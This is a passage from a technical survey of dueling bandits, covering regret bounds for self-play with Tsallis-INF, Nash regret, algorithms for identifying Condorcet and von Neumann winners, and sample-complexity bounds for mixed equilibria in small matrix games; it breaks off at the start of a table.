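In the last row, the bound is larger than the worst-case bound. The regret still stays within order √(KT), because Tsallis-INF guarantees this for each copy against any opponent. The learner therefore doesn't have to know in advance whether the matrix is favourable.

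If the smallest margin were exactly zero, the tied option would belong to the largest support. This would raise s from 3 to 4 and remove the option from ω, so the bound would drop back to about 24,700. But 100 million duels are far too few to distinguish a margin of 0.00001 from zero, so this jump must come from the bound, not the learner's behaviour.

The proof above shows how to avoid it. Subtracting Δ(i)·pₜ(i) is optional, so we can count any option outside the support as though it were inside. A near tie then adds no more to the bound than one extra member of the support would, and the values in the last two rows of the table also drop to about 24,700. Counting all K options this way gives the worst-case bound, √((K − 1)·T). Many near ties still make the bound large, as in the hard example with one hidden winner.

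### When there is a Condorcet winner

With a Condorcet winner, s = 1 and the √T term vanishes. This is because the sum in the proof may leave out one option, which here is the winner's whole support, and every other option has a positive Δ(i) to subtract. The SPAR2 bound still contains √T when s = 1.

Saha and Gaillard had already shown this for dueling bandits, also by sparring with Tsallis-INF, and they give explicit constants. Converted to margins, their worst-case bound is 8·√(KT) + 2. With a Condorcet winner, the main term of their bound is (16·ln T + 48)·ω. For ten options and a million rounds, the worst-case bound is about 25,300. If one option wins 90% of its duels against each of the others, their full bound is about 3,200. If it wins only 55%, the full bound is about 24,400, so a margin of 0.1 barely improves on the worst case over this many rounds.

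Earlier algorithms for this case had regret bounds that grew with 1/Δ² for the smallest margin Δ, or with K². The dependence on ω is the best possible up to constants. Ito and colleagues prove that any algorithm with sublinear regret on every matrix has regret of at least order ω·log T on some matrix with the given margins, even if it controls both sides of the game.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the copies' current strategies also stop cycling, so they no longer need to be averaged. Ito and colleagues show that the current strategies' expected exploitability then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the margins.

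Saha and Gaillard compared their version with four other dueling algorithms on matrices of ten options, averaging over 20 runs. Their version generally had the lowest regret, with Double Thompson Sampling close behind in some cases. It also did best when they flipped 20% or 40% of the results. Four of their matrices come from a model that gives each option a numerical strength, which rules out cycles, so the results on those matrices provide little evidence about mixed winners.

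### When one option has most of the weight

The support size treats a mixture of 98%, 1% and 1% like one of three equal parts, although the former is nearly a single option. Ito and colleagues prove a further bound that uses the winner's weights. For duels it is

R(T) = O(γ·√(T·log(K/γ²)) + (K/c)·log T), where γ = Σᵢ √w(i) − 1.

If there are several winners, γ is the largest value that any of them gives. The value is 0 for a winner with a single option, 0.73 for one with three equal weights, and 0.19 for one with weights of 98%, 1% and 1%.

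The number c measures how quickly exploitability rises as a mixture moves away from the winner. Every mixture's exploitability must be at least c times its distance from the nearest winner, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the lopsided rock-paper-scissors game from the first section, c = 0.05. Moving one percentage point of the winner's probability from paper to rock produces a mixture at distance 0.02 that is exploitable by only 0.001.

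To test this bound, Ito and colleagues used a game with two actions for each player and the following payoffs to the row player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 3ε |
| Row 2 | 1 − ε | 2ε |

At equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1 − 3ε, and the column player chooses column 2 with probability 1 − ε. As ε shrinks, each player's strategy approaches a single action, so the √T term shrinks in proportion to √ε. But c equals ε, so the logarithmic term grows as 1/ε. At ε = T^(−1/3), both terms are of order T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

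The experiment compared Tsallis-INF with Exp3 and a version of UCB, using 512 trials for each of a range of values of T, with ε set to T^(−1/3). From T = 100,000 upwards, the regret of Tsallis-INF grew at close to the predicted rate of T^(1/3). However, the game changes with T, so the experiment does not show that regret grows this slowly on any fixed matrix. The game also isn't a dueling problem, because its payoff matrix is not skew-symmetric.

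A dueling problem can have the same structure. Suppose rock always beats scissors, but paper beats rock and scissors beats paper only by a margin of ε. The winner then plays paper with probability 1/(1 + 2ε), which is 98% for ε = 0.01, and c = ε/2. With ε = T^(−1/3), the bound is again of order T^(1/3), whereas always playing paper would give regret of εT = T^(2/3). But because of its 1/c term, the bound falls below √(KT) only after more than ten trillion rounds, even with all constants set to 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a practical benefit than the theorem is.

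### Whether a mixed winner makes √T unavoidable

None of these works proves that regret must grow as √T on a fixed matrix with a mixed winner when one learner controls both sides. The lower bound of Ito and colleagues covers only games in which each player has a single best action. They also cite a proof that √T regret is unavoidable in the worst case, but the worst case allows the margins to shrink as T grows. With a margin of about 1/√T, even two options, which cannot form a cycle, force regret of order √T.

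Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) prove a closer result in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*. In any game with two actions per player whose only equilibrium mixes both actions, an adversary can force the other player's regret to grow as √T. This holds even if that player knows the payoff matrix, because the regret comes from the opponent's unpredictability. A dueling learner has no such opponent, since it chooses both options itself. If it knew the matrix, it could draw both from the von Neumann winner in every round, and no fixed option would have a positive expected margin against its choices.

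There is some reason to expect regret of order √T when the winner mixes over a cycle. In the lopsided game, raising rock's margin over scissors from 0.6 to 0.6 + 1/√T raises the winner's probability of playing paper by about 0.4/√T, but T duels are too few to distinguish the two matrices reliably. The learner's history cannot be much closer than 1/√T to both winners, so on at least one of the matrices its exploitability is likely to be of order 1/√T and its regret of order √T. With a Condorcet winner and clear margins, such a small change would not change the winner.

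This argument has two gaps. First, the altered matrix depends on T, so the argument does not rule out slower growth in regret on each fixed matrix. Second, the argument concerns regret in a single run, measured against whichever option turns out best in that run. The theorems for Tsallis-INF bound the average regret over runs, measured against an option fixed in advance. In that average, playing paper too often in one run can cancel out playing it too rarely in another.

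If the support is large only because of exact ties, the √T term is unnecessary. For example, when five options tie with one another and beat all the rest, the learner can play any of the five and only has to stop playing the others. Saha and Gaillard's simple elimination rule does this with regret that grows logarithmically in T.

### Nash regret

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves a bound of order log²T for every finite zero-sum game, including games with mixed equilibria. This may seem to settle the question, but it concerns a different kind of regret. The Nash regret of a player compares the rewards it earned with the value v of the game:

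Nash regret = T·v − E[Σₜ rₜ],

where rₜ is the player's reward in round t. The ordinary regret of each copy in sparring compares its rewards with those of the best fixed option against the same opponent. Nash regret is never larger, since an equilibrium strategy earns at least v per round against any opponent, and some fixed option does at least as well as that strategy.

Maiti and colleagues argue that Nash regret better reflects what two self-interested competitors want. In rock-paper-scissors, for any low-regret algorithm a player uses, some adversary can make the player's ordinary regret grow as √T, but that adversary's own losses grow in proportion to T. No firm competing for customers would accept such losses just to increase a rival's regret.

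They also show that standard methods have Nash regret of order √T even in small games with clear differences between payoffs. In one such game, row 1 gives a reward of 0.75 or 0.25, depending on the column, and row 2 gives 0 or 1. The game's value is 0.5, and against an opponent who picks each column half the time, both rows earn 0.5 on average. A learner that uses only the rewards of its rows might then play them equally often, although the equilibrium gives row 1 a probability of 2/3. If the opponent shifts its play towards the first column by just 1/(100√T), the learner cannot detect the change within T rounds and loses √T/400 in total. Playing the equilibrium of the estimated matrix also leads to Nash regret of this order, and so does a version of UCB for matrix games.

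Their own algorithm avoids this by reacting to the opponent's choices. It plays close to an estimated equilibrium and, after each round, shifts slightly towards the actions that do better against the column the opponent just played. If the opponent exploits an error in the estimate, those choices help correct it; otherwise, the algorithm receives at least the value of the game. Its Nash regret is of order log²T, but for games larger than two by two, the proof requires a noisy observation of the entire matrix in every round.

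Zhang removes this requirement. The learner sees only the opponent's action and one noisy payoff per round, and its Nash regret is still at most a constant times log²(eT) against any opponent, where the constant depends on the payoff matrix. The main difficulty is that the opponent may rarely play some columns, so the learner's estimates differ widely in accuracy. Zhang's algorithm assigns the highest possible payoff to entries it has seldom observed and scales its adjustments to the remaining uncertainty. If the learner can't see the opponent's actions, Nash regret of order √T is unavoidable even in some games with two actions per player.

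A dueling learner does see both actions, because it chooses them. But the value of a symmetric game is zero, and one copy of the learner wins whatever the other loses, so their Nash regrets always add to zero, however badly the learner plays. In the lopsided game, if the learner plays scissors against scissors in every round, neither copy has any Nash regret, while the learner's ordinary regret grows by 0.6 per round, the margin by which rock beats scissors.

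Letting two copies of Zhang's algorithm play each other doesn't solve the problem either. The guarantee would ensure that neither copy wins much from the other, but a third option might still beat both. If the opponent knew the matrix and always chose the best reply, low Nash regret would imply low exploitability, because the opponent would take advantage of every weakness. But the second copy has to learn the best reply from the same duels.

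## Identifying a single winning option

When the von Neumann winner is a single option c, a learner can identify it exactly because there are no weights to estimate. The number of duels needed depends mainly on Δ(i), the margin by which c beats each other option i, and one option that almost ties with c can account for nearly all of the duels. But if the learner is allowed to assume that a Condorcet winner exists, it can sometimes rule out such an option by finding a third option that clearly beats it, without determining whether c does.

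### The inverse-square benchmark

The majority rule from the first section needs 2·ln(1/δ)/Δ² duels to decide which of two options is better, and no method can do much better. At a margin of Δ, the better option wins a duel with probability (1 + Δ)/2. The learner has to distinguish this from a margin just below zero, where the other option is better and each wins about half the time. A win multiplies the odds in favour of Δ by about 1 + Δ, and a loss multiplies them by about 1 − Δ. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is therefore

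½(1 + Δ)·ln(1 + Δ) + ½(1 − Δ)·ln(1 − Δ) ≈ Δ²/2.

Each duel moves the log-odds by only about Δ²/2 on average, because wins are only slightly more common than losses and their effects nearly cancel. Reducing the chance of error to δ requires moving the log-odds by about ln(1/δ), which takes about 2·ln(1/δ)/Δ² duels.

Confirming that c beats every other option means doing this K − 1 times, so the natural benchmark is

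H = Σ 1/Δ(i)² over all options i other than c.

Suppose c beats eight of its nine rivals by 0.4 and the ninth, r, by 0.02. In the sum of 1/Δ(i)², the eight contribute 1/0.4² = 6.25 each, or 50 together, and r contributes 1/0.02² = 2,500, which is 98% of the 2,550 total. Checking all nine margins with Hoeffding's inequality and a total error probability of 5% takes about 26,500 duels, of which about 26,000 are between c and r. The sum of 1/Δ(i) that governs regret, ω, is only 70, and r contributes 50 of it.

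The learner does not know at the start which option is c. It could test all 45 pairs, but if two weak options were more closely matched than c and r, testing them would take up most of the duels.

### MidSearch

*Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner can find c with about as many comparisons as it takes to check it. Earlier methods reached the benchmark H only by assuming that the options have a consistent order and that the margins obey further rules. The new algorithm, MidSearch, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. It keeps a list of candidates and a list of challengers, both starting with all K options.

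1. For each challenger, duel it against randomly drawn candidates and estimate how the middle of the field does against it. The estimate should lie between the median and the upper quartile of the candidates' margins.
2. Select the challenger for which this value is lowest. At least half of the candidates clearly lose to it.
3. Duel every candidate against this challenger and drop the worse half.
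4. Halve the list of challengers in the same way, using the candidate that does best against the middle of the field. Continue until two candidates and two challengers remain, then test all four pairings.

Option c survives step 3 because it loses to no other option, while at least half of the candidates lose clearly to the challenger. The algorithm finds such a challenger because c is on the list, and the selected challenger does at least as well as c by the measure in step 2.

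The algorithm can leave near ties unresolved in the early rounds. If n candidates are left, fewer than a quarter of them can have 1/Δ(i)² above 4H/n, since the sum would otherwise exceed H. The rest lose to c by at least ½·√(n/H), so the algorithm only needs to estimate margins to within a fraction of √(n/H). This takes on the order of H/n duels per estimate and H duels per round. As the lists get shorter, the algorithm can use more duels for each estimate, and it settles the closest comparisons when few options are left.

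The precision depends on H, which the learner doesn't know. MidSearch therefore starts with an optimistic guess of the typical margin, checks the resulting option directly against all the others, and halves the guess if the check fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds c after on the order of

H · log(K·log H/δ) · log K

duels. The constant is large. As written, step 1 draws batches of 474 random candidates even if only ten exist, and Maiti and colleagues used a leaner version in their experiments.

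Those experiments used matrices in which a second option loses to c by a small margin but always beats everything else, so that it can easily be mistaken for the winner. With 32 options, margins of 0.1 and 0.2 for c, and a budget of 170,000 duels, uniform sampling found the winner in 99 of 300 runs. An earlier algorithm based on confidence bounds found it in 121, and self-play with a variant of Exp3 found it in 282. On matrices of 1,024 options, MidSearch still found the winner almost every time.

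Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues give a lower bound of order H·ln(1/δ) in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits*. This suggests that MidSearch is optimal up to logarithmic factors, but the bound applies to learners that must also detect when no Condorcet winner exists.

### Identification by self-play

Sparring with Tsallis-INF is designed to keep regret low, but it also identifies c. Ito and colleagues let the two copies play for T rounds and then check which option each copy chose most often. Each time a copy chooses an option other than c, the regret measured against c grows by at least Δmin, the smallest of the margins Δ(i). The total regret is of order ω up to logarithmic factors, so on average the copies choose other options about ω/Δmin times. Once T is a large enough multiple of ω/Δmin, c is the most frequent choice of both copies with probability at least 3/4. Repeating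 the procedure about ln(1/δ) times and taking a majority vote reduces the error probability to δ. Choosing T requires an approximate value of ω/Δmin, which MidSearch does not need.

In the ten-option example, ω/Δmin is 70/0.02 = 3,500, not much more than H = 2,550. The difference can be larger with more options. Suppose c beats n options by a margin of Δ₁ and one further option by only x·Δ₁. Then

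(ω/Δmin)/H = (1 + nx)/(1 + nx²).

This ratio is 1 when x = 1 and rises to about √n/2 near x = 1/√n. It falls back towards 1 as x shrinks further, because the near tie then dominates both quantities. Ito and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds order √K for any matrix.

The experiments with 1,024 options are consistent with this, because they covered only values of x above the formula's peak at about 1/33. Maiti and colleagues gave each algorithm a fixed multiple of the benchmark and found that Tsallis-INF became less accurate as the smallest margin fell from 0.2 to 0.025. The other margins were 0.2, so x went down only to 1/8, and the results don't show whether the ratio of duels to the benchmark grows without limit or peaks as the formula predicts. Ito and colleagues tested smaller values of x on similar matrices with 256 options and 512 trials per setting. They found a turning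 point at x = 1/20, close to the formula's peak of 1/17. They describe it as the point where the ratio is smallest, but by the formula it should be largest there.

### Ruling out a close rival through a third option

A learner that must notice when there is no Condorcet winner has to determine the sign of the small margin between c and r, because c would not be a Condorcet winner if r narrowly beat it.

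Saad and colleagues study a learner that can take the existence of a Condorcet winner for granted. If some option d clearly beats r, such a learner knows that r is not the winner, whatever happens between r and c. Let M(i) be the largest margin by which any option beats i. For margins of up to 0.5, they show that the average number of duels is at least

ln(1/(4δ)) · Σ 1/M(i)² over all options i other than c.

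If r loses only to c, then M(r) = 0.02 and the sum in the ten-option example is again 2,550. If an option d beats r by 0.4, the sum drops to 9 × 6.25, or about 56. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound falls from about 4,100 duels to about 90. This doesn't require a cycle, since c can beat both d and r while d beats r. The sum equals H only when c is the strongest opponent of every other option. This holds in models that give each option a numerical strength and let the margin grow with the difference in strength, so the two lower bounds agree there.

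M(i) is also the exploitability of always playing i, so ruling out an option takes many comparisons only if that option is nearly unbeatable. When r loses only to c, naming r by mistake gives an answer with an exploitability of 0.02. When d beats r by 0.4, the same mistake is far more serious, but the learner needs far fewer comparisons to avoid it.

The learner still has to find d. If s of the K options beat i by at least m, a random opponent is one of them with probability s/K. The learner must then try about K/s opponents, with about 1/m² duels for each, before it confirms the result with about ln(1/δ)/m² more. Choose a number s(i) for every option i other than c, and let m(i) be the s(i)-th largest margin by which i loses. The two costs are of order

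search: Σ K/(s(i)·m(i)²) + ln(1/δ)·max over i of K/(s(i)·m(i)²)

confirmation: ln(1/δ)·Σ 1/m(i)²

A small s(i) selects a stronger opponent, so confirmation takes fewer comparisons, but such opponents are rarer and harder to find. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm of Saad and colleagues uses at most, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of H·ln(1/δ) and the total number of comparisons for finding an opponent and confirming the result under the best choice of s(i). The algorithm does not require that choice as an input. The logarithmic factors are substantial and include a sixth power.

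In the ten-option example with d, setting all constants to 1 and δ to 0.05 gives about 750 comparisons for the search and 170 for confirmation, compared with 7,600 for H·ln(1/δ). The reduction can be much greater in a large field. Suppose c beats each of 999 other options by only 0.02, but each of these loses to half of the others by 0.4. With the same constants and δ, comparing the options directly with c takes about 7.5 million comparisons, while using other rivals takes about 31,000.

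The algorithm works by elimination. In each round, it searches all K options for a strong opponent for each remaining option and estimates the margin between the two with fresh duels. To get the option's score, it adds a second estimate, a value between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter of the option's margins against the other remaining options. It then drops the eighth of the remaining options with the lowest scores. The second estimate helps keep c from being dropped when it almost ties with some option, because c's worst margin is then close to zero and barely distinguishes it from the others, but its margins against most options may still be large. The algorithm repeats the elimination, doubling the budget each time, until either all the options it dropped had clearly negative scores or the last remaining option clearly beats every other option in direct duels.

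Saad and colleagues also prove that learners cannot avoid the search cost in general. For any matrix without ties, they rearrange the entries so that c still wins and every other option loses by the same margins as before, but to different opponents. On some such rearrangement, any valid learner needs at least the search cost, up to logarithms, with probability at least δ. The rearrangement is necessary because a learner designed for one particular matrix could be built to try the right opponents from the start.

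These bounds concern the number of duels that a learner stays below with probability 1 − δ, which can be much larger than the average. If a search misses the strong opponent once in a hundred runs, those runs add little to the average, but when δ is one in a million, the bound has to cover them too. This requirement adds the factor ln(1/δ) to the number of duels the search needs. An earlier method by Zohar Karnin avoids this factor in the average as δ tends to zero, but has another term that grows at least as fast as K².

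In simulations with 64 options, the new algorithm used fewer duels than MidSearch at every tested size of the margins among the losing options. Karnin's method was competitive when these margins were large, but the number of duels it used rose much faster as the number of options increased from 100 to 900. Saad and colleagues scaled each method by a constant chosen beforehand to offset loose theoretical constants, so the growth rates are more informative than the exact differences.

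### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament is a simpler way to find c. Two options duel until one is clearly ahead, and the winner advances to the next round. There are only K − 1 matches. A wrong result between two options other than c does no harm, so the learner only has to get c's roughly log₂K matches right.

Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, build a tournament around an arbitrary starting option. They divide the other options into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on, hold a knockout within each block, and match its champion against the best option so far. Each block receives a share of the permitted error in proportion to its size. The largest blocks thus have the most lenient tests, which keeps the total number of duels proportional to K. If g is the smallest margin between any two options, the average number is at most of order

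(K/g²)·(ln(1/δ) + ln(1/g)).

This bound assumes that there is a Condorcet winner and that no two options are exactly tied. It uses the smallest margin for every match, so it can be much larger than H. With g = 0.02 in the ten-option example, K/g² is 25,000, while H is 2,550.

A near tie between two weak options can delay the whole tournament, because the learner cannot tell that neither is c. Wang and Ding held c's margin at 0.6 and reduced the smallest margin among the other options. The average number of duels grew by a factor of about 4.6 each time that margin halved.

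If the learner knows a number g no larger than any of c's margins, it can stop each match after about 2·ln(4/δ′)/g² duels, where δ′ is the permitted error for that match. It then advances whichever option has won more. Matches involving c remain reliable, and the results of other matches don't matter. The total number of duels is of order K·ln(1/δ)/g² in every run, even when other options tie exactly. Learning such a g from the duels without losing these guarantees is an open problem.

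The tree has no clear advantage for identification alone. In the experiments, it took 10% to 20% more duels than an ordinary knockout among all the options. Wang and Ding designed it to supply a good starting option for algorithms that then minimise regret.

### When there may be no Condorcet winner

A knockout tournament always produces a champion, even in rock-paper-scissors, where another option beats whichever one wins. The elimination method of Saad and colleagues can also produce a false winner in that case. Every option clearly loses to another, so eliminating two of them can seem justified. MidSearch fails more safely, because its direct check would keep rejecting the candidates and the algorithm would never stop.

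Haddenhorst and colleagues require the learner to name the Condorcet winner if there is one and to answer "none" otherwise. They call this testification, a blend of "testing" and "identification". They assume a low-noise condition, meaning that the margin between every two options exceeds a known number h in absolute value.

To name a winner, the learner must establish that one option beats every other. To answer "none", it must find, for each option, a rival that beats it. Neither answer requires comparing every pair. If duels had no noise, 2K − ⌊log₂K⌋ − 2 pairs would be enough for K options, and no method could guarantee an answer with fewer. The learner can hold a knockout tournament, which uses K − 1 pairs, and then match the champion against the options it has not yet met. With ten options, this takes at most 15 of the 45 pairs.

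When duels are noisy, the algorithm repeats each one until one option leads by a fixed number of wins. For K = 10, h = 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, the required lead is 28. Reaching it takes about 280 duels on average at a margin of 0.1 and about 70 at a margin of 0.4, so fifteen pairs take at most about 4,200 duels on average. In general, the number of duels is of order K·ln K·ln(1/δ)/h². Up to a constant, this is a factor of ln K above the worst-case lower bound of (K − 1)·ln(1/δ)/h².

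In 25,000 runs on random matrices of five options, with all margins above 0.1, this algorithm succeeded more often than one that first identifies a candidate and then verifies it, given the same number of duels. It still did when Haddenhorst and colleagues set h to 0.4 or 0.6, far above the smallest margins that could occur.

The test can also run in the background while another algorithm chooses the duels. On a matrix of 13 options without a Condorcet winner, an algorithm that assumes one exists had regret, measured against the Copeland winner, that grew in proportion to time. When the learner switched to an algorithm designed for Copeland winners based on the test's result, its final regret was only a constant amount higher than if it had used that algorithm from the start.

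As h approaches zero, the lower bound grows without limit. So if margins may be arbitrarily small, no learner can guarantee a finite limit on the average number of duels that holds for every matrix. It can still finish on any particular matrix without ties by testing the pairs more and more precisely. Not knowing the margin adds little to the number of duels. According to a result that Wang and Ding cite, testing a single pair with an unknown margin Δ takes on the order of ln ln(1/Δ)/Δ² duels for some arbitrarily small margins, compared with 1/Δ² when Δ is known.

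Now suppose that c beats eight options and ties exactly with r. Slightly raising c's probability of beating r makes c the Condorcet winner, and slightly lowering it means that c is not. A learner that reliably stopped after a finite number of duels on the tied matrix would give nearly the same distribution of answers on both altered matrices, so it would often be wrong on at least one of them.

The low-noise condition makes the existence of a Condorcet winner testable because that property depends only on which option wins each pair. Haddenhorst (2022) proves in *Testing Coherence and Identifying Winners in Dueling Bandits* that the condition is not enough for testing several stricter forms of transitivity, which also restrict the sizes of the margins. For example, a rule that c must beat r by at least as much as d does can be violated by an arbitrarily small amount even when all three margins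 are large. A learner can therefore find out whether c beats every other option, but it may be unable to confirm that c is each option's strongest opponent. When c is each option's strongest opponent, H is the right benchmark for a learner that assumes a winner exists.

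## Identifying a mixed winner

A near tie can decide whether the von Neumann winner is a single option or a mixture. Suppose that option 1 beats option 2 by 0.8, option 2 beats option 3 by 0.8, and option 3 beats option 1 by a small margin b. In a three-way cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the winner is

w = (0.8, b, 0.8)/(1.6 + b).

With b = 0.02, this mixture plays options 1 and 3 each about 49.4% of the time and option 2 about 1.2%. But if option 1 instead beats option 3 by 0.02, it beats both rivals and is the winner by itself.

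### What the exact answer costs

To name the exact winner, a learner must determine which of these two matrices it faces. Only duels between options 1 and 3 help, because the other margins are the same in both. Each one moves the log-odds between the matrices by about 2b² on average, which is 0.0008 for b = 0.02. A learner that errs with probability at most δ on either matrix needs an average total change of at least ln(5/(12δ)), or 2.12 for δ = 0.05, and therefore at least 2.12/0.0008, or about 2,650, duels on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2·ln(1/δ)/b², or about 15,000, duels are enough for the simple majority rule.

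Much of the gap between these figures comes from whether the learner knows the size of the margin. If it knows that the margin is 0.02 in one direction or the other, it can duel until one option leads by 74 wins, which takes about 3,300 duels on average. If it doesn't, each duel moves the log-odds by only about b²/2, as in the previous section, and the lower bound rises to about 10,600.

A wrong answer does little harm, however. If the options form a cycle and the learner names option 1, option 3 beats option 1 by b. If option 1 is the true winner and the learner names the mixture, option 1 beats the mixture by 1.6b/(1.6 + b), which is slightly less than b. With b = 0.02, no rival wins more than 51% of its duels against the wrong answer.

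| Margin b | Duels needed on average, at least | Duels for the majority rule | Exploitability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 | 150 | at most 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 2,650 | 15,000 | at most 0.02 |
| 0.002 | 265,000 | 1.5 million | at most 0.002 |

The learner can also hedge by playing options 1 and 3 half the time each, which has an exploitability of b/2 on both matrices. For b = 0.02 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, a learner that knows the two large margins therefore needs no duels between options 1 and 3. If it doesn't know the size of the third margin, it can estimate that margin to within ε, which keeps the exploitability below ε by the earlier argument about errors in the matrix. For ε = 0.1, this takes about 740 duels however small b is, whereas finding the exact winner takes more duels as b shrinks.

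### Why the winner jumps

When b is zero, any mixture of options 1 and 3 that gives option 1 at least half of the probability is a winner. If b is slightly positive, the only winner is a mixture close to the even one, and if b is slightly negative, the only winner is option 1. A tiny change in one margin can therefore shift half of the probability. Exploitability doesn't jump, because every mixture that wins at b = 0 remains nearly unbeatable when b is small.

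Efron's dice behave the same way. In this set of four dice, each die beats the next one two thirds of the time, the last beats the first, and dice 2 and 4 tie exactly. *Sample Complexity of Identifying the Nonredundancy of Nontransitive Games in Dueling Bandits* (Lu and Kijima, 2025) cites a proof that the winners range from an even mixture of dice 2 and 4 to a mixture that plays dice 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. If die 2 had a tiny advantage over die 4, the mixture of three dice would be the only winner, and if die 4 had the advantage, the winner would be close to the even mixture of dice 2 and 4.

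### Two ways to be nearly right

The example compares just two matrices. For arbitrary matrices with mixed equilibria, exact rates are known only for very small games. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, study games in which one player chooses among n rows and the other between two columns. Each play reveals one noisy entry of the payoff matrix. They distinguish two goals for a learner that outputs a strategy for each player:

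- An ε-good solution has an expected payoff within ε of the value of the game.
- An ε-Nash equilibrium leaves neither player able to gain more than ε by switching to another strategy.

Every ε-Nash equilibrium is ε-good, but in a dueling problem an ε-good pair of mixtures can be far from equilibrium. When both players use the same mixture, skew-symmetry makes their expected payoff zero, which is the value of the game. Even the worst mixture, played against itself, is therefore ε-good for every ε. The ε-Nash condition is the useful one because a mixture played against itself satisfies it exactly when its exploitability is at most ε.

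A simple matching game shows why the two goals require different amounts of data. The row player receives 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise, so at equilibrium each player mixes its two actions evenly. If estimation errors lead both players to choose the first action with probability 0.51, the expected payoff is 0.5 + 2·0.01² = 0.5002, only 0.0002 above the game's value. But a player who knew the other's strategy could gain about 0.01 by switching. The error in the payoff is proportional to the product of the two players' errors, while the gain from switching is proportional to a single error. With n observations of each entry, the players' errors are of order 1/√n, so finding an ε-good solution takes on the order of 1/ε observations, while finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes on the order of 1/ε².

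For games with two actions per player and a unique mixed equilibrium, Maiti and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Let Aᵢⱼ be the payoff for row i and column j, let Δmin be the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column, and let D = A₁₁ − A₁₂ − A₂₁ + A₂₂. Let p be the probability with which a player uses its less frequent action at equilibrium, taking whichever player's probability is larger. The numbers of observations, apart from a factor of ln(1/δ), are then of order

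ε-good: min{1/ε², max[1/Δmin², 1/(ε·|D|)]}

ε-Nash: min{1/ε², max[1/Δmin², p²/ε²]}.

The paper writes p as a ratio of payoff differences. The term 1/Δmin² accounts for the comparisons needed to learn the order of the entries, which determines whether the equilibrium is mixed. A near tie makes this term large, but taking the minimum with 1/ε² caps it. If the equilibrium is pure, the paper's upper bound for both goals is min{1/ε², 1/Δmin²}.

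In the matching game, Δmin = 1, D = 2 and p = 1/2. For ε = 0.01, with all constants set to 1, the formulas give 50 observations for an ε-good solution and 2,500 for an ε-Nash equilibrium. The next game has the same tolerance but a much less balanced equilibrium:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1.1 |

Here each player uses one action about 92% of the time, so p is about 0.08. Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes about 100 observations, compared with 10,000 at the general rate of 1/ε².

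The proof of the lower bound for ε-Nash equilibria explains why the bound depends on p. Maiti and colleagues take the given matrix and two altered versions of it. In one, they add 3ε/p to the first row and subtract it from the second, and in the other they do the reverse. (If p belongs to the column player, they alter the columns.) No pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium of all three matrices, so the learner must distinguish entries that differ by about ε/p, which takes on the order of p²/ε² observations. A given strategy can tolerate larger changes in payoff when p is smaller.

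These formulas don't apply directly to dueling problems with mixed winners. Such problems have at least three options, because with only two, the better option wins outright. But a similar effect occurs with three options. In the lopsided rock-paper-scissors game from the first section, the winner plays rock 30% of the time, paper 60%, and scissors 10%. An error of 0.01 in the margin between rock and scissors therefore changes any option's margin against the winner by at most 0.003. The same error in a margin that involves paper can cause a change of 0.006. A learner could therefore use fewer duels on rock against scissors than on the other two pairs.

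### Finding the support when one player has two actions

With n rows and two columns, a unique equilibrium uses at most two rows. The learner first has to find out which rows these are, and the difficulty depends on how close the unused rows come to being useful. Let V be the value of the game. Maiti and colleagues measure the closeness of an unused row i by

rᵢ·(V − the payoff of row i against the equilibrium column strategy),

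and define Δg as the smallest of these numbers. The factor rᵢ lies between 0 and 1. To compute it, take the difference between the two payoffs in each row. Then rᵢ is the sum of the differences for the two rows in use, divided by the sum for all three rows. The gap therefore counts for less when the payoffs in row i differ widely, because such a row is more sensitive to errors in the column player's estimated strategy.

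Suppose we add a third row with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.3 to the matching game. Against an even mixture of the columns, its average payoff is 0.45, 0.05 below the game's value. Multiplying this shortfall by the row's factor, 2/2.3 = 0.87, gives a Δg of about 0.043. If the row's second payoff were 0.38, the shortfall would be only 0.01, and Δg would drop to 0.009.

The algorithm observes every entry equally often, first until it can tell whether the equilibrium is pure, and then until its estimate of Δg clearly exceeds the possible error. This takes on the order of max{1/Δmin², 1/Δg²} observations per entry, up to logarithmic factors. With constants set to 1, 1/Δg² is about 530 for the original third row and 12,300 for the altered one. If the algorithm finds the support, the learner can continue with the remaining 2×2 game. If it reaches about 1/ε² observations per entry first, it stops and returns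 the equilibrium of the estimated game, which is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

For three rows, there is a matching lower bound of order 1/Δg². It applies even to a learner that only has to find an ε-good solution, if ε is small enough compared with the gaps in the game. With a larger ε, the learner can stop before finding the support.

According to Maiti and colleagues, larger games are harder because the size of the support is unknown and the equilibrium has no simple formula. Cramer's rule expresses the weights as ratios of determinants, so a general analysis would have to show how small errors in the matrix entries affect the determinants.

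### Does the winner use every option?

Lu and Kijima study a narrower question that leads to the same difficulty. Their learner must decide whether every von Neumann winner gives positive probability to all K options. In each round, it holds one duel for every pair. For even K, the answer is always no, because a unique winner gives positive probability to an odd number of options.

For three options, the von Neumann winner is mixed exactly when the options form a cycle. Let Δ be the smallest margin in absolute value. Lu and Kijima prove that deciding whether the winner is mixed takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ² rounds, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their lower bound uses the construction from the start of this section, in which changing the sign of the smallest margin breaks the cycle.

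With five or more options, the winner can change even when no two options are close to a tie. The following matrix is a case of their hard example:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
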